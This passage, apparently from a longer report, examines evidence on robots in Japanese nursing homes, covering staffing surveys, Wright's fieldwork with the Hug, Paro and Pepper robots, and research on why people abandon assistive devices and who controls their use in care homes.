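Better evidence on residents comes from *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025). The researchers ran their own survey, which followed Japanese nursing homes over time and recorded which robots each home had and which tasks the robots performed. Homes that adopted robots again employed more people and had less trouble keeping them. The relationship was strongest for non-regular care workers and for monitoring devices. When a home acquired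 a type of robot, robots did a larger share of the matching tasks, and care workers focused more on what Lee and colleagues call "human touch" tasks.

Residents in homes with robots had fewer pressure ulcers, and staff restrained them less often. ITIF's *Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), a summary by an American technology policy institute, reports that pressure ulcers declined by 26% and falls at night by 7%, while productivity and revenue each rose by 2%. The figures come from surveys in early 2020 and 2022.

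Pressure ulcer rates are a good test of how homes used the time robots saved. These sores develop when someone stays in one position for too long, and preventing them often requires a worker to turn the person regularly. If homes had used robots mainly to cut staff, ulcers should have become more common. The decline in restraint use is perhaps even more revealing, because it concerns residents' freedom. Staff who worry that a resident will fall may use a belt or rails to keep her in bed, and a sensor that alerts them when she gets up gives them an alternative. Night falls did not rise as restraint became less common, so residents do not seem to have become less safe as they gained freedom.

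In a research brief on the study, Lee and colleagues report that mobility robots, which help residents with everyday movement, were associated with more falls. They suggest that vulnerable people may get into difficulty when they use new technology to move about more. A home that judged these robots only by falls would stop using them. But a resident might accept the extra risk if the robot lets her walk to the dining room, so a home that wanted to serve her would have to ask whether she does.

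The practical size of these benefits depends on how common the problem was. In a hypothetical home with 100 residents, four of whom have pressure ulcers, a 26% reduction would spare about one person. That is well worth having, but it is a smaller change than the percentage suggests. The homes also reported their own results, according to *Using robots in nursing homes brings about higher staff retention*, an Engineers Ireland news article on the study. A home that has just bought robots may be keener to record improvements than problems.

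Following the same homes over time helps separate the effects of robots from lasting differences between homes, but not from other changes made at the same time. A new manager might buy sensors, retrain the night staff and stop using bed rails in the same year. The pandemic also disrupted staffing and visits throughout the study period, and homes that could still introduce new machines may have been coping better in other ways. In their 2026 article, Eggleston and colleagues therefore describe the later study's results as correlations.

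The care industry already widely measures ulcers and restraint use. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that the outcomes a home measures will improve, so these results do not show whether company or conversation suffered. The shift towards "human touch" tasks is more direct evidence that they did not, although the phrase could cover washing and turning residents as well as sitting with them.

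Experienced workers may have gained least. According to Lee, as quoted by Engineers Ireland, robot use was associated with more demand for part-time and less experienced employees and less demand for experienced ones. Homes may have hired this way to cope with a staff shortage, since a sensor can alert a newcomer to something an experienced colleague would have noticed unaided, or to save money, since newcomers are paid less. The survey can't show which purpose they had.

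### For-profit homes and looser staffing rules

Every home in the 2017 study was non-profit. Hart and colleagues' theory predicts more cost-cutting in for-profit homes because their owners can keep the savings, and the Japanese results don't contradict this.

The homes also averaged far more staff than the law required, so the results may not apply to homes close to the legal minimum. Private care homes, the main type that can apply for the relaxed ratio, are usually staffed closer to that minimum.

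In 2017, moreover, buying monitors did not yet let a home meet its night staffing requirements with fewer people. It does for some homes today, so the survey's results are a poor guide to how their managers will use the machines.

The machines have also changed, and the study treats a home with one bed sensor the same as a home with sensors in every room. A few sensors are unlikely to let a home cut a night worker. Sensors in every room, with software that filters out unimportant alerts, might make that possible, but they might also prevent more falls and give staff more time with residents. The 2017 estimates don't show which effect would be larger.

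Eggleston and colleagues tried to repeat the analysis with 2018 data but could not, because subsidies had spread so quickly that prefectures no longer differed enough. Researchers can still compare homes with and without robots, but whether a home buys them depends on how well it is equipped and managed. In a more recent study that Eggleston and colleagues discuss, Tosaka, Funada and Goto (2026) pooled three years of Japanese data and found robots mainly in larger facilities with younger staff, more equipment and someone in charge of personnel. The study did not estimate the effects of robots on staffing or care.

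The relaxed staffing standard may now offer a better test than the subsidies did. Researchers could measure how private homes change after approval and compare them with similar homes that keep the ordinary ratio. They could use paid hours for each type of worker and independently checked records of ulcers, restraints and falls.

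## What happened when three robots entered one nursing home

Surveys can count the workers in nursing homes with robots, but they show little about how those workers spend their days. The anthropologist James Wright spent seven months in one Japanese nursing home to find out. He observed how staff worked before three different robots arrived, how they used them, and what happened after the robots were gone. He reported the results in a 2019 article and a 2023 book, *Robots Won't Save Japan*.

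### A home where staff lifted by hand

Sakura, Wright's pseudonym for the home, was a special nursing home in Kanagawa Prefecture, near Tokyo. It had 80 residents and 37 care staff, and about half the staff were temporary or part-time. The residents' average age was 89. More than half used wheelchairs, and almost all had some dementia or a serious physical disability.

Care workers moved residents by hand. Marshall (2023), in *Review of Wright, James. Robots Won't Save Japan*, reports that each resident who needed lifting needed it eight times a day. Allison, in a review of *Robots Won't Save Japan*, gives 400 lifts a day, which would be about right for 50 residents. Wright told Danely, in *Relatives and Robots*, that over 80% of the care workers had back pain. Allison gives 58%, perhaps counting only pain that came from lifting. In *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of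 the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, Wright explained that the workers also talked to residents constantly, even while lifting them or brushing their teeth.

Wright had also spent three months at the state research institute that ran Japan's main care robot project. Its engineers treated care as a series of separate actions, such as pushing a wheelchair or talking to someone. He calls this "algorithmic care". As far as he knew, the engineers visited a care home only once in that time. At Sakura, lifting and talking usually happened together, but treating them as separate tasks implies that a machine can take over the lifting without changing the talking.

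### Hug, the lifting robot

Sakura tried each robot for six weeks. Hug is a heavy, boxy machine with an arm. A worker positions the resident over the arm, presses a button to raise her, wheels her to a bed, chair or toilet, and lowers her. Staff rejected Hug, perhaps more firmly than either of the other robots, although it had seemed the one they were most likely to welcome because back pain was so common at Sakura.

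Some workers found Hug scary and expected residents to dislike it. When residents tried it, a couple said it was uncomfortable and others said it was fine. The staff took the discomfort as a sign that Hug was unsafe. They also wanted to care for residents with their own hands, and one told Wright that it was disrespectful to move old people around "like a piece of luggage". Many avoided ordinary slings too, so they probably objected to mechanical lifting in general.

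Hug also created work because staff couldn't leave it in a corridor or bedroom, where a resident might trip over it or press a button by mistake. Someone had to fetch it for each lift and put it away afterwards. The robotics researcher Hundt (2024) adds in *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?*, a review of Wright's book, that such a machine can be too large for existing rooms and hallways and can cause traffic jams.

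If fetching and storing Hug added two minutes to each lift, 400 lifts a day would take about 13 extra hours of work. A single Hug couldn't have done them all, since it would have had to lift someone every three and a half minutes, day and night. In the health ministry's trial, a transfer aid saved time because one worker could do what had taken two, so a home where staff usually lift alone would save no time that way.

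A machine that protects workers' backs may be worth using even if it is slower, and six weeks is too short to find out whether it prevents injuries. But the workers Hug would have protected turned it down. They may have underestimated the risk to their health, or decided that close contact with residents was worth some pain.

Staff joked and gossiped with residents while lifting them. Such contact has a practical use, because care workers often sense that a resident is becoming ill from small changes in how she behaves with them. A worker steering a machine may miss those changes.

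### Paro, the robot seal

Staff expected Paro to be the easiest of the three, since a resident can hold it. For the first few days, they and many of the residents were delighted with it. Then one man found the zip under its fur and tried to take off its skin. The staff thought this was dangerous and moved Paro to a table he couldn't reach from his wheelchair.

A woman at another table began wheeling herself back to her room with Paro on her lap and tucking it into bed. She talked to it, often in tears, and eventually refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. She appears to be the resident the book calls Ito, who had dementia and was fond of animals.

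The care workers disagreed about whether this was good for her. Hundt quotes some who found Paro "really good for Ito" because it stimulated her. Others worried that it was making her dementia worse by encouraging her to retreat into her room, away from other people. The staff eventually decided that residents should have Paro only for a fixed time and under supervision. Supervising took effort, so they often put Paro out of reach.

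Unlike the Australian trial of Paro, Sakura had no research assistants to deliver and collect the seal, so busy care workers had to take it from a woman who wanted to keep it. Wright's article mentions a similar case, described by the researcher Cathrine Hasse, in which caregivers reorganised their routines to watch residents more closely.

### Pepper, the exercise leader

Pepper is a humanoid robot about four feet tall, with a touchscreen on its chest and wheels instead of legs. SoftBank, which sold it, advertised its ability to read emotions from people's faces, but customers rarely used this feature. At Sakura, staff wheeled it to the front of a large room, where it played music, gave instructions and demonstrated upper-body exercises.

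The residents were interested in Pepper but mostly didn't do the exercises. Those at the back couldn't see it properly, and its high voice was hard to hear. So a care worker stood next to it, repeating its words and copying its movements. Staff also had to explain every day what Pepper was, cope with a poor Wi-Fi connection and restart the robot when it failed. They still enjoyed having it.

Before Pepper came, leading the session took skill, because the worker had to hold people's attention and respond to them. With Pepper, the home still needed a worker at the front, but her job was now to copy the robot. The session took more staff time than before, because staff also had to set up the robot.

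Sakura may have wanted Pepper for more than saving time. In Wright's article, the home's manager compares Pepper with Kabochan, a companion robot in the form of a soft-toy boy, which the manager considered "good sales material" but "not a real robot". The manager was keen to have Pepper sing the national anthem or local songs to impress residents and staff, though the trial model didn't let the home choose the songs. A robot bought partly to impress people can serve that purpose even if it doesn't reduce the number of workers needed for the exercise class.

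Others besides Sakura found Pepper hard work. The World Economic Forum's *Robots are helping to take care of Japanese senior citizens* (2018) reports that about 500 Japanese care homes were using it, and that a SoftBank manager acknowledged some workers found it difficult to set up. The workers wanted it to obey voice commands and move around by itself, which SoftBank hoped to make possible that year. Eight years later, Gulf Today's *AI is coming for our aging parents ready or not* (2026) describes a columnist's visit to Tokyo nursing homes, where a Pepper was slumped in a corner until someone restarted it for an exercise class. A human handler stood beside it, making the same movements.

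### Why Sakura kept none of them

According to Allison, the director decided at the end of the trials that none of the three robots had saved enough labour. Saving labour was a reasonable test for a home whose staff were often hard pressed, but Paro would have failed it even if it had made Ito much happier, because her happiness didn't save anyone time. When care workers learned what the robots cost, they asked why the money couldn't go into their pay.

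Neither the staff nor the home opposed technology in general. They used iPads for notes and records, and the home eventually adopted robot vacuum cleaners, which took over a job that the care workers disliked and that involved little contact with residents.

In the 2019 article, Wright argues that the robots "displaced rather than replaced" human labour. Sakura still needed the same people, but they now spent part of their time looking after robots. Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's list of the tasks, which included moving the robots, cleaning and maintaining them, starting them up, explaining them to residents, watching over them and storing them. The engineers sometimes didn't regard this as work, but a few minutes an hour mattered to staff who were already running down corridors to answer calls. Five minutes an hour would take 40 minutes out of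 an eight-hour shift.

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's models, new human tasks can appear when machines take over old ones. The new tasks at Sakura needed less skill than the old ones and left less time to talk with residents. The workers described good care as being close to people, sometimes with the word *yorisou*, which Danely translates as "snuggling up", and they felt that the robots made them more distant. Allison reports that the workers liked the job largely for its slow pace and homely atmosphere, despite the low pay. Many operators buy robots because they struggle to keep staff, but a home that loses those qualities may find it even harder.

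Hug seems to have made conversation a separate task that workers had to find time for, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory would predict. However, Wright didn't time conversations before and after the robot arrived.

Human contact isn't always kind. In *Assembling Sociality in Caring Spaces*, Kodate, Kohli and colleagues (2024) recall the Irish home Áras Attracta, where a 2014 documentary exposed staff abusing disabled residents. What a resident loses when a machine takes over depends on how the staff treated her.

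### Could robots make it easier to hire migrants?

Wright thinks care robots could increase immigration to Japan, although Japanese politicians have often presented them as an alternative to it. Care work in Japan normally requires good Japanese and some knowledge of local customs. Japanese care workers told him, for example, that foreign colleagues couldn't be properly accepted because they didn't know the traditional songs. If a robot leads the singing and the exercises, the worker beside it needs much less of this knowledge. Wright describes the resulting care as "culturally odorless", meaning it no longer depends on a particular culture.

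Financial pressure could push homes the same way. With fixed prices, a home that spends much more on robots has less left for wages. Wright suspects that robots like these would work on a large scale only in bigger homes with less skilled and worse-paid staff. Migrants, who may have trouble changing employers or complaining in Japanese, could fill many of those jobs.

Sakura gave up its robots, so its experience can't test this prediction. Lee and colleagues' survey offers some support, since homes with robots wanted more inexperienced workers and fewer experienced ones. But technology can also help migrants do the whole job. When the care company Benesse introduced digital records, migrant workers found typing Japanese much easier than writing the characters by hand, and their Japanese colleagues no longer had to correct their notes (Vogt and König, 2021, *Robotic devices and ICT in long-term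 care in Japan*). These workers could take on more of a care worker's duties, which would be a reason to pay them more.

The choice between robots and migrants also leaves out people who already live in Japan. Marshall points out that most care workers are middle-aged married women, and that tax rules discourage them from earning more than a part-time wage. Over 60% of housewives say they would like to work more but don't because of those rules. If the government changed the rules, homes could get more hours from the staff they already have.

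### Was Paro good for Ito?

Hundt agrees with much of Wright's book but thinks it says too little about how residents saw the robots. Most people in a nursing home are disabled, and disability activists have long demanded "nothing about us without us". The book describes what Ito did with Paro, a robot seal, and how the staff interpreted it, but doesn't consider whether she had good reasons for wanting to be alone with the robot.

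Hundt suggests several reasons why Ito may have taken Paro to her room. Some people with dementia, like some autistic people, find ordinary noise and light overwhelming, so the shared dining room may have been too much for her. Stroking Paro may have calmed her. Taking it to her room may also have been a way to show, without saying so, that she wanted to be left alone. Other care home residents have found Paro calming and good company. If Ito felt the same, the staff took away a comfort and pushed her back into a room that upset her.

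This is speculation about a woman Hundt never met, and he acknowledges that his examples might not apply to anyone in the book. He also doesn't think every home should buy a Paro. He lists its cost, the extra work for staff, the risk of infection and the stigma of using it as drawbacks, and he wants strong evidence before homes introduce any robot.

Wright's observations answer part of the criticism. Ito often cried and refused to eat or sleep without Paro, so the staff had reasons to worry besides disapproval. A frail person who won't eat without a particular object may come to harm if it breaks or someone else is using it. The staff had also known Ito before Paro arrived and could see how she had changed.

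But people can cry from relief as well as distress. Letting Ito have Paro at the table, as she wanted, would have been the simplest way to get her to eat. The staff also had to supervise the seal, which gave them a reason to limit its use, so they were not neutral judges. Wright himself notes that researchers have interpreted similar reactions both positively and negatively.

His evidence therefore explains why the staff restricted Paro but can't establish that Ito was better off without it. To find out, someone could have asked her each day whether she wanted Paro, and compared her sleep, meals and distress on days with and without it. An ordinary soft toy would also have been worth trying, since soft toys gave residents in the Australian trial about as much pleasure as Paro did.

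The criticism applies to Hug as well. Allison writes that some residents didn't mind the robots or even welcomed them, and that the objections came from staff. A resident who thought Hug was fine had no more chance to use it than one who hated it. The staff said it was disrespectful to her, but she might have preferred it to being lifted by someone with a bad back.

Relatives may have different views. For *Professional Women and Elder Care in Contemporary Japan*, Aronsson (2022) interviewed 12 women with careers and ageing relatives. She concludes that machines such as Hug tend to make people more anxious about care, while social robots mainly ease their anxiety. But a daughter's relief that her mother has a companion doesn't establish that her mother wants one.

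Disabled people may also want something other than a better robot. *Touch Future x ROBOT*, Berthin's thesis based on fieldwork in Japanese robotics laboratories and among disabled people, describes friction between researchers looking for technical solutions and activists campaigning for independent living without barriers. Similarly, a quieter place to eat might have helped Ito more than any machine.

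### Similar chores in other homes

Vogt and König visited four other Japanese homes for about half a day each in early 2019 and interviewed their managers. One home had bought powered suits to support workers' lower backs. Even a trained worker needed at least 30 minutes and a colleague's help to put one on, so the home stopped using them. The home had also put a Pepper robot at its reception desk, but visitors found it alienating, and when Vogt and König came, the robot was standing around the corner under a grey blanket.

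Another home had bought a bed that splits in two. One half becomes a wheelchair, so nobody has to lift the resident. The surface was so slippery that workers had to hold residents tightly to stop them sliding down. The workers covered the surface with a blanket, but it could get caught in the mechanism. The director had also bought cleaning robots so that care workers could concentrate on care, but the staff disliked them, and Vogt and König worried that residents would trip over them. Sakura had accepted its robot vacuum cleaners, so the type of machine alone doesn't determine whether staff will use it.

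The most successful purchases were often simpler. The home that gave up the powered suits was happy with its headsets, which let workers talk to each other with both hands free. Benesse reported good results from a nappy it had developed with a manufacturer, which stayed dry for up to eight hours instead of the usual two. It said staff had fewer changes to do, especially at night, and residents slept better. Benesse was describing its own product, but the nappy could plausibly save labour where Hug didn't, since staff don't have to fetch it from a store room, restart it or explain it.

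A robot can create work for staff even if it never touches a resident. In 2022, Kodate and colleagues tested an air-purifying robot for eight weeks each in a Dublin care home and a Tokyo one. In each home, two units shared the robot but only one had its charging point, so staff from the other had to fetch it. In Dublin, a slip-resistant floor made the robot harder to steer. Covid restrictions prevented the researchers from regularly observing how residents got on with the robot, and their evidence comes mainly from 14 professionals.

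Tamaki-Welply (2026) spent 69 hours observing three robots in Japan and France in 2022 and 2023. In a quiz for five people with dementia, an engineer in the room used a computer to control one of the robots, a small French humanoid called Nao. A psychologist, a therapist and a care assistant were also there. When Nao asked what day it was, the psychologist repeated the question. When several residents gave the right answer at once, Nao sometimes failed to praise them.

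The next session was an obstacle course. A man called Yves had watched the others and remembered most of the moves, but when he set off before Nao's instruction, a therapist told him to wait and listen. She explained afterwards that learning to hold back was part of the exercise. That may be good therapy, but it also meant Yves had to wait for a robot's instruction when he already knew what to do.

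The Japanese robot, Lovot, is soft, warm and roughly the shape of a small animal. It rolls around and approaches people. One resident straightened her back in her wheelchair to try to touch it, and another stopped on her way to rehabilitation to pick it up. Residents kept calling Lovot over to play during exercises. A therapist wanted them to exercise and controlled the robot's settings, so she would choose one that kept it still.

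None of these researchers followed staff using monitors through a night shift, so evidence about nights comes mainly from interviews and workers' own time logs. A bed sensor should create fewer chores than Hug because it stays under the mattress. But somebody has to adjust it and respond to its alarms, as staff found with the ceiling sensors in the Dutch home.

### Would newer robots do better?

Six weeks gave Sakura's staff little time to get used to each robot, and the home had no reason to rearrange its rooms or routines for a machine that would soon be gone. A home that bought several lifting robots and kept them near the residents who needed them might get better results. But Wright interviewed managers and staff at several homes that had bought care robots, and found substantial evidence that the homes had largely stopped using them within a few months. Sakura's experience seems fairly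 common, although a few interviews can't establish how common.

His findings are also compatible with the surveys that found more staff in homes with robots. Monitors were the most common robots in those homes, and Sakura didn't test any. Homes where a robot had failed may also have got rid of it before they were surveyed, which would leave mainly the successes.

Companion robots developed since Wright's fieldwork can use large language models, whereas Pepper could manage only a basic conversation. South Korean welfare programmes have given older people 14,000 Hyodol dolls, which talk with the help of ChatGPT, according to a Gulf Today column. At one nursing home, the columnist found both the makers of AI companion toys and the care workers hopeful about them. Wright thinks some newer technology could help, such as software that predicts falls.

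Better AI could remove some of the work that robots created at Sakura, but probably not all of it.

| Work at Sakura | Could better AI remove it? |
|---|---|
| Fetching Hug and putting it away | Only if the robot can move safely through busy corridors by itself |
| Restarting Pepper and finding a connection | Partly, but the home still needs reliable equipment |
| Repeating Pepper's words and movements | Probably, if the robot notices who hasn't heard or understood |
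| Explaining the robot to residents every day | Perhaps, if they're happy to hear it from the robot |
| Deciding how long Ito could have Paro | Probably not, and a toy that talks might make it harder |

Physical care has been harder to automate than conversation. Giulia De Togni, a researcher writing in Asia Times in 2026, watched engineers in Tokyo test a humanoid robot that lifted a mannequin from a bed. They had repeated the test hundreds of times over several weeks, with mixed results. Many of the robots she saw worked in rooms with cleared floors and adjusted lighting, and people controlled some of them partly or entirely remotely. These robots may improve quickly, but a nursing home will still have crowded corridors and residents who move unexpectedly.

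A newer robot could most easily pass the test that Sakura's director applied by holding conversations. If a talking robot seal could keep Ito company all afternoon without supervision, it would save labour in a way that Paro never did. The director would then have to decide whether staff should spend the time saved with Ito or with someone else, or whether the home needed them at all.

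## Why people stop using assistive devices, and who is able to stop

Sakura's director decided to keep none of the robots, and its care workers decided how long Ito could hold Paro. Research on abandonment, which means ceasing to use an assistive device after obtaining it, mostly concerns people who make such decisions themselves. Whether someone still uses a device a year later seems to be a simple test of whether it serves her, if she can choose to stop. The test can mislead in a care home, because the person living with a device often has no way to stop its use.

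### Four reasons for giving up a device

In *Predictors of Assistive Technology Abandonment*, a survey that later studies still quote, Phillips and Zhao (1993) asked 227 American adults with various disabilities how they had chosen and obtained their devices, how well the devices worked, and whether they still used them. Respondents had completely abandoned 29.3% of the devices. This is a share of devices, not of people, so someone who gave up a walking frame might still depend on a wheelchair. People abandoned mobility aids more often than other types, and were most likely to stop using a device in the first year or after five years. They may have stopped early because the device never suited them, and later because it wore out or no longer matched their needs.

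People were more likely to abandon a device if nobody had considered their opinion when choosing it, if it was easy to obtain, if it performed poorly, or if their needs or priorities had changed. Easy procurement probably matters because nobody has checked whether the device suits the user's home and what the user wants to do, and because the user loses little by putting it away.

*Assistive Technology Abandonment* (Petrie, Carmien and Lewis, 2018) reports that a change in the user's needs had the strongest association with abandonment. Someone's sight may get steadily worse, or a tremor may come and go with medication. If the device is hard to adjust, it stops suiting the user even though it works as well as it did when new.

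*Understanding the Lived Experience of Five Individuals with Mobility Aids* (Walsh and Petrie, 2016) includes an interview with a woman in Britain who had multiple sclerosis, and her case shows how these factors can combine. The National Health Service gave her a walking frame that didn't fold or fit in a car, and a wheeled walker whose brake she couldn't work with her weak left hand. It had nothing else to offer, and nobody asked later how she was getting on. She gave up both devices, bought a light folding walker online and used it all the time.

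The second woman had asked for a walker with a seat and got one. It rolled away even with the brakes on, and sitting on it frightened her. But she kept it, took it out now and then when she dared, and told nobody at the health service about the problem. "I suppose I am getting used to it," she said. In a survey of abandonment, the first woman would count as two failures and the second as a success, although the first was much better off.

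Phillips and Zhao's survey can't establish that any of the four factors causes abandonment. People who have given up on a device may remember having had less say in choosing it than they did. Research that follows people over time offers some support. *Nonuse and Nonpurchase of Assistive Devices After Stroke* (Ro, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of bathing, dressing and toileting aids that hospital therapists had recommended. Patients who had a choice of device were more likely to use it after going home, but choice was not retained in the final statistical model. Their opinion of the device, their anxiety and their recall of the training predicted use better.

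### Matching the device to the person

The psychologist Marcia Scherer has worked longest on preventing poor choices of device. Her Matching Person and Technology model grew out of research for her 1986 dissertation, according to *background expertise*, a page about her career. *Minor Resistance* (2025), a paper on power in the adoption of assistive technology, explains that the model treats abandonment as a mismatch between a device and the person's needs, values and surroundings.

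Scherer's questionnaire puts the model into practice. A person answers 54 questions about her abilities, her quality of life, and personal factors such as mood, independence and family support. She answers another 12 about what she expects from a particular device. After using it for a while, she answers those 12 again so a therapist can compare what she expected with what she got. The process takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's *Assistive Technology Device Predisposition Assessment*, a guide Scherer helped update.

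In a 2005 study, trainee counsellors in 25 American states used the questionnaire with 159 people. Three or four months later, one group rated their match with their device 6.2 out of 10, and a later group rated theirs 8.1. The ratings don't show whether people would have chosen worse without the questionnaire, and some participants were friends of the trainees.

An older test of the questionnaire is more relevant to care homes. Thirty professionals and graduate students rated the same three potential users. They agreed well about the device and how each person would use it, but poorly about the person's character and motivation. Care homes often rely on professionals to judge what a resident would want, and the raters disagreed on that part.

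*Predisposition to the Use/Non-Use of Mobility Aids in People with Neurological Impairment* (Jiménez Arberas, Pousada García and Ordoñez Fernández, 2026) tested the questionnaire on 80 people in Spain, of whom 14 (17.5%) had stopped using a mobility aid. Three items correlated with stopping: wanting to go to school or work, often feeling frustrated, and often feeling angry. But with 66 items and the usual 5% threshold, about three would correlate by chance. The researchers found no significant differences between the people who had stopped and those who hadn't.

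The study also links stopping to feeling healthier, though this is based on patterns in the answers of the 14 people who stopped. It included only people with normal scores on a test of memory and thinking, so it has little bearing on residents with dementia.

### From 8% to 78%

Wessels, Dijcks and colleagues (2003) reviewed earlier studies of devices that services had provided and found that all reported high rates of non-use. But in Dutch surveys from 2001 and 2003, 92% of the 2,272 respondents were using the device their health insurer had supplied. *From abandonment to adoption* (2026), a review of aids for blind and partially sighted people, calls the basic research on abandonment limited and outdated, and gives older abandonment rates of 17% to 50% for optical aids.

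| Devices and users | Rate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Many types, American adults | 29.3% | Devices completely abandoned |
| 14 types, Dutch insurance customers | 8% | People not using the device when surveyed |
| Hearing and mobility aids, Italy | 17.9% | People no longer using the device within seven months, including those who never began |
| Optical aids, older studies | 17–50% | Devices abandoned |
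| Hearing aids | Up to 78% | Highest rate reported |

Ro and colleagues report that in the Italian survey, 40% of the people who weren't using their device had never used it, or about 7% of everyone interviewed. They couldn't have tired of a hearing aid or wheelchair they had never used, so the problem probably lay in how the service chose it or handed it over. The true rate may be different, because only 749 of the 3,791 people telephoned completed the interview.

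In an earlier survey of 558 people served by four Italian centres, 19% had stopped using their device, with rates ranging from 13% to 24% across the centres. These differences were associated with how each centre was managed, the procedures its professionals followed and how it followed up with people. The centres may also have served different kinds of people. Even so, a high abandonment rate can be due to poor service as much as to a poor device.

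### Older people and digital devices

Studies of digital devices tend to be small and short. *Perceived Benefit and Satisfaction With a Tablet Computer and an Emergency Smartwatch* (2024) reports an eight-week pilot in which six older people used an emergency smartwatch throughout and two others stopped within the first three weeks. Two people with tablets stopped after a week.

*Exploring the Discontinuous Usage Behavior of Digital Cognitive Training Among Older Adults* (2025) followed 19 people with mild cognitive impairment who tried a mental exercise program. After a month, only six had kept up the recommended 90 minutes a week. The other 13, or 68%, had used it occasionally or stopped. They had begun with vague expectations that the training didn't match, and they weren't sure it was helping. The 68% isn't comparable with the rates in the table because it includes people who still did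 some of the exercises.

Many more interviews cover why older people and their carers reject technology. *Patient and Carer-Related Facilitators and Barriers to the Adoption of Assistive Technologies* (2025) reviewed 95 studies of devices such as sensors, alarms and health apps in community settings. The barriers included privacy, cost, poor usability, stigma, the loss of human contact and a perceived lack of need. Calling a perceived lack of need a barrier assumes that the person is wrong about what she needs, when sometimes she will be right.

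AI may change both assistive devices and why people stop using them. *From abandonment to adoption* reports that 87% of blind and partially sighted people are interested in using AI assistants, but found hardly any data on how many stop using such apps. As the people who started the mental exercises discovered, interest before trying a product is a poor guide to whether someone will keep using it.

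### What abandonment rates get wrong

A person may stop using a device because she has recovered. Ro and colleagues interviewed ten Korean adults who had been disabled for nearly 14 years on average after a stroke. All five who had used a walker had stopped, as had all nine who had used a standing frame and eight of the ten who had used a manual wheelchair. The only reason they gave for no longer using walkers was that they could now walk better. For the frames and wheelchairs, they also mentioned cost, bulk or a replacement, so recovery was only part of the reason. Four of the six who had used ankle braces had stopped, mainly because their limbs kept changing and the braces no longer fitted.

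Ro and colleagues reserve "abandonment" for devices that don't suit the person or her surroundings, and use "discontinuation" when she no longer needs the device. People may also stop using a device because a better product replaces it. Petrie and colleagues call this a "good" type of abandonment, and give the example of blind people who used to carry a gadget that told them the colour of their clothes and now use a phone app.

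Researchers don't agree on how to count such cases. *From abandonment to adoption* counts a switch to a different kind of device as abandonment, while Ro and colleagues call it a change in use when someone replaces a device with another for the same activity. They also count a device as in use if the person has used it at least once in the past three months. By that standard, many of the people who only occasionally did their mental exercises would count as users. One group of reviewers examined 27 articles on the subject in depth and found that only 10 defined their terms.

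The Korean findings are also weakened by their reliance on memory. Participants had to recall why they gave up devices many years earlier, and relatives or other carers supplied some of the answers. A person who stopped using a walking frame because it embarrassed her may later say that she didn't need it, and both could have been true at the time.

Petrie and colleagues want researchers to record use as it happens, alongside later interviews. They developed a phone app that sends people with mobility aids a questionnaire at seven unpredictable times a day. People report what they were just doing, whether they were using the aid, whether it caused problems, and how they feel. Each questionnaire should take no more than two minutes, for a total of up to 14 minutes a day. A second app lets people report problems as soon as they occur, and sensors attached to the aid can record when it moves.

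The 2018 paper covers only the pilot. People found the questions quick and easy to answer, but phones in power-saving mode delivered some questions late or not at all. The method should detect when someone leaves a walker in the hall on rainy days, which a yearly survey would miss. But it requires people who can answer a phone and describe their own experience. For a resident with advanced dementia, an observer would have to record her reactions and may misread them.

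### From the cupboard to the ceiling

A woman who dislikes her walking frame can put it in a cupboard without anyone's permission, though she may fall as a result. Care home residents have much less control over the devices in the home.

| | Walking frame at home | Transfer aid | Communication robot | Bed or ceiling monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who usually chooses it | The user or her therapist | The home, sometimes with its workers | The home | The home |
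| Who may benefit | The user | Workers' backs; the resident, if the lift is gentler | The resident; staff, if it keeps her occupied | Staff, through fewer rounds; the resident, through faster help or better sleep |
| Who can stop using it | The user | Workers | Staff; the resident can also ignore it | The manager; the resident can usually only ask |
| What low use may mean | It doesn't suit her, or she has recovered | It is slow, or workers dislike it | Staff have no time to bring it | Staff switch it off or ignore alerts |

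The worker and the resident are both users of a transfer aid. A home could follow Phillips and Zhao's advice fully by consulting its workers, and still buy a machine that they are happy to use and residents hate. The opposite happened at Sakura, where staff turned down Hug although some residents had found it fine. Residents can object to the machine, but they still need some way to get out of bed.

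A communication robot depends on staff time. If care workers had to sit with 20 residents one at a time for three 15-minute sessions a week, the same number of sessions as in the Australian trial of the robotic seal Paro, they would need 15 hours a week. A busy home might leave Paro in a cupboard even if all 20 residents loved it, and the robot would then count as a failure in a survey.

A ceiling monitor keeps working whether or not anyone likes it. Changed needs can lead people to abandon other devices, but a sensor that is standard equipment stays in place. If a woman who used to get up at night becomes unable to leave her bed, the sensor remains in her room, and the next person to move in gets it too.

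Use of a device can differ widely from preference for it, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 residents could each have a frame, a robot and a monitor, and half of them like each device. The 50 who like the frame keep it, as do ten who dislike it but have no alternative. Staff have time to offer the robot to only 20 residents, and they choose those residents without asking them. The manager puts a monitor in every room.

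| | Residents using it | Users who dislike it | Residents who would like it but go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame, if the user decides | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Robot, if staff decide | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Monitor, if the manager decides | 100 | 50 | 0 |

The monitor has by far the highest rate of use, at 100%, and the most unwilling users. Its rate shows only that the manager wants it or has not taken the time to remove it. The robot's 20% reflects how much time the staff have. The frame's rate is the only one that indicates much about what users think, and even then one in six of its users would rather have something else.

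Continued use can still be evidence about the deployer. If a care home keeps paying for a monitor after the subsidy ends, and its staff still answer the alerts, the home has probably found that the monitor helps with the work. This may help residents too, but someone would have to check whether it does.

Japan's generous subsidies make procurement easy for care homes, which might encourage them to buy devices they haven't thought through. The required improvement plan and outside advice should reduce that risk. But both concern whether a device suits the home's work, and a device can do that without suiting the resident.

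### Who agrees to monitoring

Hall, Brown Wilson and colleagues (2017), in *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, write that monitoring appeals to homes because it offers more safety, more freedom for residents and less work for staff. A resident may also want the first two. If a home would otherwise lock the garden door, a tracking device that lets her go out could be well worth wearing. But according to *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice* (2025), bed and room sensors are also spreading faster because hospitals and nursing homes are short of nurses, which is mainly the home's problem, although it affects her too.

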